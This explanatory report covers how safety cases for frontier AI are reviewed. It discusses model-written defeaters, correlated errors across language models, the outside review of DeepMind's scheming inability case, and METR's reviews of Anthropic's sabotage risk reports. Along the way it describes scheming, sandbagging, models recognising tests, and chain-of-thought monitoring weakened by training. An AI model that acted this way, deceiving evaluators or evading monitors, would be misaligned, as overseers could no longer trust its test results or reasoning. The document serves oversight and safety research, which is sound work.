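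False alarms matter less if a model only suggests doubts. Viger and colleagues argue that an invented fact is more dangerous in an argument for safety, where it can create false confidence, than in a doubt that somebody will investigate. They report that in their related work, engineers who used model-written defeaters considered a broader range of doubts. But somebody still has to sort the suggested doubts. Rohlinger and colleagues built software to rate such doubts, and it achieved an average F1 score of 0.84 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, with 1 as the best score). The software predicts whether experts would find a doubt specific and reasonable, not whether the doubt is justified.

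### Do copies of a model count as different reviewers?

Suppose the supplier runs one model ten times, and each run finds 30 per cent of the gaps. If every gap has a 30 per cent chance of turning up in each run, independently of the other runs, the ten runs together will find about 97 per cent of the gaps. If every run finds the same gaps, the total will stay at 30 per cent.

Research on other tasks suggests that the truth may be closer to the second figure. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities, and found that the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. If n answers have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of

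n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent answers. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones. However many times the supplier ran the model, the number could never exceed 1 / 0.906, which is also about 1.1.

Different models give more variety, but less than their number suggests. In the same study, answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5.

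It helps to choose models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same company or share an architecture. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong, so they may miss fewer gaps but be more likely to miss the same ones.

A majority vote among models would discard much of the variety that remains among them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. Reviewers of an assurance case can investigate a doubt that only one model raised, but somebody still has to tell the good doubts from the bad ones.

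None of these studies tested models on finding gaps in assurance cases, where their output may vary more from run to run than their answers to a factual question. The studies also didn't assign each copy a different angle, which might help, as it seems to help human readers. Assigning a copy the operations angle might lead it to check whether staff can match the log with the calendar, but no copy can take into account how this clinic's help desk finds bookings unless somebody has written it down.

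The same problem affects a proposal in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* to estimate probabilities with a Delphi panel of language models. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. A panel of models could make the estimates easier to reproduce, but it may also reproduce any error the models share. The paper also recommends having people from outside the developer search for defeaters.

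For the booking case, the supplier could count all runs of one model as a single reviewer that is good at checking structure but has no experience of the clinic. The supplier could ask the model to look for unsupported claims, undefined terms and words that different authors use differently. The human reviewers should finish their own lists before they see the model's, because a long, fluent list could persuade them that the review is already done.

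## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety cases

In April 2026, a team of six published a review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, working almost entirely from public documents. In 2025, Anthropic had an internal and an external group review a similar document and gave both groups confidential material. These reviews were not experiments, but together they show what several people can find in an AI developer's argument and how much that depends on what the developer lets them see.

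### How six people reviewed Google DeepMind's case

DeepMind's scheming inability safety case rests on the claims that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini lacks at least one of them. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each reviewer spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months across the team. The team knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, but some members had never worked on a safety case. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the team used.

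After a week of background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down their doubts and whether they thought it was complete. The team then examined the case's scope, drew a model of the system, brainstormed routes to severe harm and weighed the evidence. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters and criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases.

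DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no other contact with the company, so when they say something was missing, they mean it was missing from what DeepMind had published.

### What the published case lacked

The reviewers could not tell what DeepMind's safety case was for. The model card for Gemini cites it, which suggests that it supported a decision to deploy, but DeepMind's safety framework calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. Each reviewer separately considered what purposes DeepMind might have had in mind, and their pooled list included 14, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

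The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case as if a deployment depended on it, which is a demanding standard for what may have been a research paper. They criticise the case for lacking a structured hazard log, a target for reducing risk and an analysis of how rigorous the argument needed to be. A company needs all three when deciding whether to deploy a system that might kill hundreds of people, though a research paper can do without them. The reviewers say these shortcomings reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

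The top-level claim was broader than the argument for it. The diagram of the case states the claim as the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming, and the abstract calls the model only "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. If so, much of the argument depends on oversight, for which the paper offers little evidence.

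DeepMind did not define severe harm in its safety case, and in an earlier paper it had left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold of more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or a billion dollars of losses from one incident.

The system was just as unclear. DeepMind had mainly tested the language model by itself. The reviewers mapped the whole deployed system as eleven components, and the tests covered only one of them. This matters for a claim that the system can't do something, because the other ten components might supply what the language model lacked in the tests. Stored memory, for example, could give it facts about its situation that it had failed to work out alone.

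The environment was "internal deployment", which might mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The case was supposed to cover immediate successors of the tested model for four months, but it set no measurable condition that would end its validity sooner. The company was presumably trying to make its models more useful during that time, and the reviewers point out that situational awareness is useful.

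The argument steps also lacked side-claims, so nothing in the case justified the assumption that the sub-claims were complete and did not affect one another. The case attached evidence directly to claims without explaining why it supported them, the same fault as in the booking table. Some of these findings concern departures from a notation that DeepMind had not promised to follow, but failing to explain why evidence supports a claim would be a gap in any notation.

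### How many of the doubts were new?

The two reviewers who divided the argument between them listed 20 defeaters. They marked ten as doubts that DeepMind had already noted in its paper.

| Part of the argument | Already noted by DeepMind | Not marked as noted |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | 0 | 1 |
| Severe harm would need both abilities | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini lacks at least one of them | 5 | 3 |
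| Total | 10 | 10 |

The even split is approximate. One of the doubts counted as new is that DeepMind set a pass mark arbitrarily, but elsewhere the reviewers quote the company calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". Counting that doubt as already noted gives 11 already noted and 9 new. Two of DeepMind's ten are also the same doubt applied to two sets of tests.

The new doubts are more informative for which parts of the safety case they address than for their number. DeepMind's own ten doubts included whether a model would need as much stealth as a highly skilled human and whether its tests measured the right things, but none concerned the wording of the top-level claim or the need for situational awareness. The reviewers objected that a model with only stealth or only situational awareness might still cause severe harm, and that the papers DeepMind cited did not show an expert consensus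 on the required level of situational awareness. One of those papers discusses alignment failures that need no situational awareness.

DeepMind was unusually open about its doubts but did not resolve them. It wrote that the case should hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. The case was therefore incomplete under the fourth condition for completeness, even before any outsider read it.

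### The three counter-cases

The counter-cases do not try to show that Gemini will cause severe harm, only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

One criticism concerns the tests and is supported by six arguments, any of which would be enough on its own. The case used eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them check essentially the same thing, whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. Of the five tests of stealth, they think two give real support to DeepMind's claim and two are weak evidence against it. A model might also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the tests can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that did not use it.

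The reviewers also weighed the evidence using the Assurance 2.0 method. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not reliably show these abilities in the tests, and weak support for the claim that it lacks them in deployment. The two reviewers who did this found the exercise valuable, but its outputs were not directly useful to the review.

Another of the six arguments would apply to any set of tests. Developers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and the reviewers say no known method can show this by observing a system's behaviour alone. DeepMind could answer the complaint about configuration files by writing more varied tests, but it would need other kinds of evidence to answer this argument, and it is not clear what would be enough for an opaque model.

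The next counter-case concerns DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the evidence as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph about how well companies have historically overseen their employees, with no threat modelling or examples. They named three counterexamples, including a case at the French bank Société Générale, and described the other two in detail. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least two billion dollars in the UK alone. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over 460 million dollars.

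The CrowdStrike incident is enough to refute the claim as worded. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, so it does not count as severe harm by their definition. Both incidents were accidents. They show that someone can do great damage without hiding anything, but they are weaker evidence about a model pursuing a hidden aim, because people might stop the model if they noticed what it was doing.

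The last counter-case is that DeepMind had tested a product but provided no assurance about the organisation around it. The reviewers wanted to know how the company controls changes to a model after testing, who checks the testing software, who can stop a deployment under commercial pressure, and how staff learn from mistakes. The 20 defeaters include nothing about change control or safety culture. This is probably because a reviewer who looks for faults in an argument one element at a time may not notice a type of evidence missing from all of them. The same team found different gaps when it changed the task, as the experiments on reading techniques would suggest.

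Another challenge came from the team's own list of routes to harm, which included accidents in which an employee gives a model too much access or approves a change too quickly. These accidents can happen even if the model lacks stealth and situational awareness. They are gaps in the argument if it claims that the model cannot cause severe harm, but not if it only addresses scheming.

### What the first readings reveal

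The reviewers' first lists are the part of the study most relevant to deciding how many reviewers to use. Many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail were already visible in those lists, "at least when aggregated across the observations of all the team". The reviewers could also tell at once that the case was incomplete. How much each reviewer noticed clearly depended on their experience with AI, testing AI models and safety assurance.

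These observations fit two explanations. The experienced reviewers may have seen different things, so that DeepMind's case needed all of them. Or one or two people may have seen nearly everything while the others added little, as one reviewer did in the study of fallacies by Greenwell and colleagues. The phrase about aggregating the observations favours the first explanation, but the paper doesn't report how many problems each person found or how much the lists overlapped. The team could have published both figures, because it had six lists made separately from the same case.

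The structured work that followed seems to have developed the early doubts more than it raised new ones. A reader may suspect on the first day that the tests are narrow, but it takes longer to go through all eleven and find that nine are alike. DeepMind is far more likely to act on the detailed finding than on the initial suspicion.

At the end of the project the team reread its first lists and found four significant points that it had never developed:

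- The case is about whether the model is able to scheme, and leaves out whether it would be inclined to.
- It treats the ability as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind calls the argument one about inability, but relies on human oversight as well.

The last two overlap with the counter-case about oversight, so the review did not lose them completely. Nobody had argued against any of the four, and the team says it might have developed them with more time. A group can therefore drop findings even without pressure to agree, because its members turn to other work. Rereading the first lists takes very little effort, and here it recovered all four.

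The study cannot show that six reviewers were better than one, because nobody gave the same case to a single expert for four months or to a second team of six. The reviewers also judged the value of their own review. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends, so some of their objections are probably overstated. Replies from DeepMind might have removed a few. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Instead, they spent much of their time constructing substitutes.

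### Anthropic's pilot: two groups with inside access

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting by itself and against its developer's intentions contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4. It called the document a risk report because it was not arguing that the risk fell below a level set in advance. The report still has the parts of a safety case, with a main conclusion, supporting claims and evidence.

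The report makes three general claims about Opus 4: it is unreliable at highly complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same across conversations. The report then argues that each of nine pathways to catastrophe contributes little risk.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, an internal group whose job includes challenging safety cases, wrote one review. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote the other. METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to the speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk from Anthropic's side. METR describes its work in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

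| | DeepMind's outside reviewers | METR, 2025 | Anthropic's internal team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Published documents | The full report, other internal documents and answers to questions | The same information as the authors |
| Contact with the developer | Brief, at the start and near the end | A shared chat channel, calls and an interview with one employee | Colleagues in the same company |
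| Timing | After publication | Before publication, with several revisions | Before publication, with several revisions |
| Verdict | Important gaps | Agreed that the risk was very low | Agreed that the risk was very low |

The difference in verdicts does not show that access makes reviewers lenient, because the groups reviewed different arguments about different models and answered different questions. METR mainly asked whether it believed Anthropic's conclusion, while DeepMind's reviewers asked whether the published argument was good enough to support a deployment. A reviewer can believe that a system is safe and still find the case for its safety incomplete.

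METR's review took almost ten weeks, from 20 August 2025 to the version of 26 October that it assessed. During the later stages, two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, showed signs that they could recognise when they were being tested. Anthropic (2025) excluded both models from the report's scope. The delay did little harm because no decision depended on this pilot, but when products change quickly, a slow review may assess a model that is no longer the most important one.

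### Checking what only the developer knows

An outsider cannot inspect everything that happened while a company trained a model, so METR wrote down ten assumptions its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each. One was that no training had quietly reduced a relevant ability. Another was that Anthropic had not withheld anything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities might be. Such a checklist makes hidden assumptions explicit and the developer answerable for them.

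Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on reading Claude's chain of thought, in which the model writes out some of its reasoning before it replies. This text is less reassuring if training has discouraged the model from writing down harmful intentions. Anthropic said on the checklist that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible.

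The company then revised parts of the report. The published version says that training probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning, and acknowledges internal miscommunication that came to light only through METR's questions. Anthropic says it has moved away from this kind of training in newer models. As an outside reviewer, METR exposed a false assumption inside the company, as the safety engineers at BlackBerry QNX did when they asked programmers about exceptions. To do this, METR needed both access and the knowledge of what to ask.

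METR tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen their employer's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person and found no substantial inconsistencies. This check is weak, since one employee may know little about most of the ten assumptions and a company trying to mislead its reviewers might easily pass it. METR also asked Anthropic to let its staff read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

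The internal documents included sample data from earlier alignment tests, evidence about the model's abilities and a draft of the internal team's review. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. But METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist because they were confidential, so readers have to trust METR's account of them, while anyone can compare the review of DeepMind's case with the public documents. Anthropic also checked METR's text before publication to protect confidential information. According to METR, this did not alter the text's conclusions or tone.

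To limit the loss from redactions, Anthropic marked each one in the public report and asked METR to comment on them. METR looked at how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were good, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified on balance. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, and Anthropic added some details.

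### What METR still disputed

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. METR dropped more than half of these after Anthropic revised its report or answered METR's questions. The final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR classed none of them as critical, meaning likely to affect the main conclusion.

Two of the three significant issues are connected. Anthropic relied on its claim about hidden reasoning when it argued that Opus 4 had not behaved deceptively in its alignment tests. But that claim covers only complex tasks, and METR thought that recognising a test might be a simple task, which the model could learn to do without writing anything down. If so, the claim does not rule out deception in the tests, which were important evidence about the model's goals. Even if each claim is true as worded, the argument connecting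 them may have a gap. METR was less worried about this because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

The other significant issue was that Anthropic did not give reasons for its ratings of how complex the harmful actions would have to be in several pathways, mainly sabotage of safety research and interference with the training data of later models. The ratings may be correct, but a reviewer can't tell, and much of the report's reassurance about these pathways depends on them.

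Some of the minor issues concern evidence that was weaker than it looked. Anthropic's auditors had found flaws that researchers deliberately trained into a model. METR found this unsurprising because the flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the trial was little evidence of whether the auditors would find subtle or rare ones. Review experiments with planted gaps have the same problem, since the reviewers' success depends partly on how well the gaps are hidden.

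METR's review also has a table of 16 claims from the report. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. One of the 14 is the side-claim that low risk on all nine pathways means low sabotage risk overall, and the whole breakdown depends on it. METR rated the reasoning for it as sufficient, but its detailed comments don't discuss what a tenth pathway might be. DeepMind's reviewers used a different method, and they recommend that reviewers make their own list of pathways before comparing it with the developer's. METR had much better access, but the method DeepMind's reviewers used was more likely to reveal a missing pathway.

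### How far did Anthropic's two reviews agree?

The internal review team and METR both agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. The speaker describes the internal team's disagreements as about framing and METR's as about details, and presents the internal review as a fact check and an independent analysis of many of the results.

The agreement is weaker evidence than two separate verdicts would be. METR received a draft of the internal review shortly after starting its own, so it may have concentrated on the same points or skipped what the internal team had already covered. Sharing the draft was sensible for Anthropic's purpose of improving the report, but it means that comparing the two sets of findings would not give a fair estimate of what both groups missed. The internal team also already had a view about part of the new argument,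 because it had written an earlier report on the evidence that Opus 4 stayed below one of the company's capability thresholds.

Anthropic largely accepted the criticism. Bowman and colleagues write that they do not endorse every concern, that more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, and that they preferred to publish without waiting for a consensus. They say the exercise led them to substantially revise their account of the threats and supported changes to training. Reviewers can improve a document considerably in ten weeks, but changing the system takes longer. The edits to the report mostly clarified how things stood in the summer of 2025 and did not introduce new safeguards.

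### The reviews of 2026

For the next review, of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had redacted from the public report, a draft of the internal team's review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic also let its wider technical staff read the redacted text, so people who worked on the model could notice a false statement about it.

In its summary, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had reservations about several sub-claims and found several weaknesses in the reasoning. It disagreed most about how sensitive the alignment tests were. It thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results and recommended that Anthropic investigate this more deeply.

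METR had raised much the same concern about Opus 4, but then it could point only to a possibility. This time it had examples of misbehaviour, none of them severe, that the tests had failed to catch. Like the incident reports in the English hospital study, these examples showed, without relying on another reviewer's opinion, that a search had missed something. METR inferred that similar behaviours might remain undetected. The recurrence of the concern also shows that a gap can remain after a review in which everyone takes it seriously, if nobody knows how to close it.

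In a separate review in 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's section on automated R&D, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves, was inadequately supported.

### Who promises outside review?

The reason for the 2025 pilot was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its own models. The policy then committed Anthropic to write a case about misalignment for any future model that passed a certain capability threshold. Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, so the pilot was practice, and Anthropic wanted to test a review process that could later support a real decision. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and based it partly on regular risk reports, according to its policy page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

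A wider promise came in September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

An external auditor might check that a company has the controls it describes and that its staff follow them, without reviewing its safety case. Such an audit is useful but does not establish whether the safety argument covers every route to harm. The value of the promise will depend on details such as whether auditors see unredacted documents, can question employees privately, and start early enough for the company to change the model. METR found out about the training pressure because it could ask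 a follow-up question and Anthropic was willing to investigate the answer.
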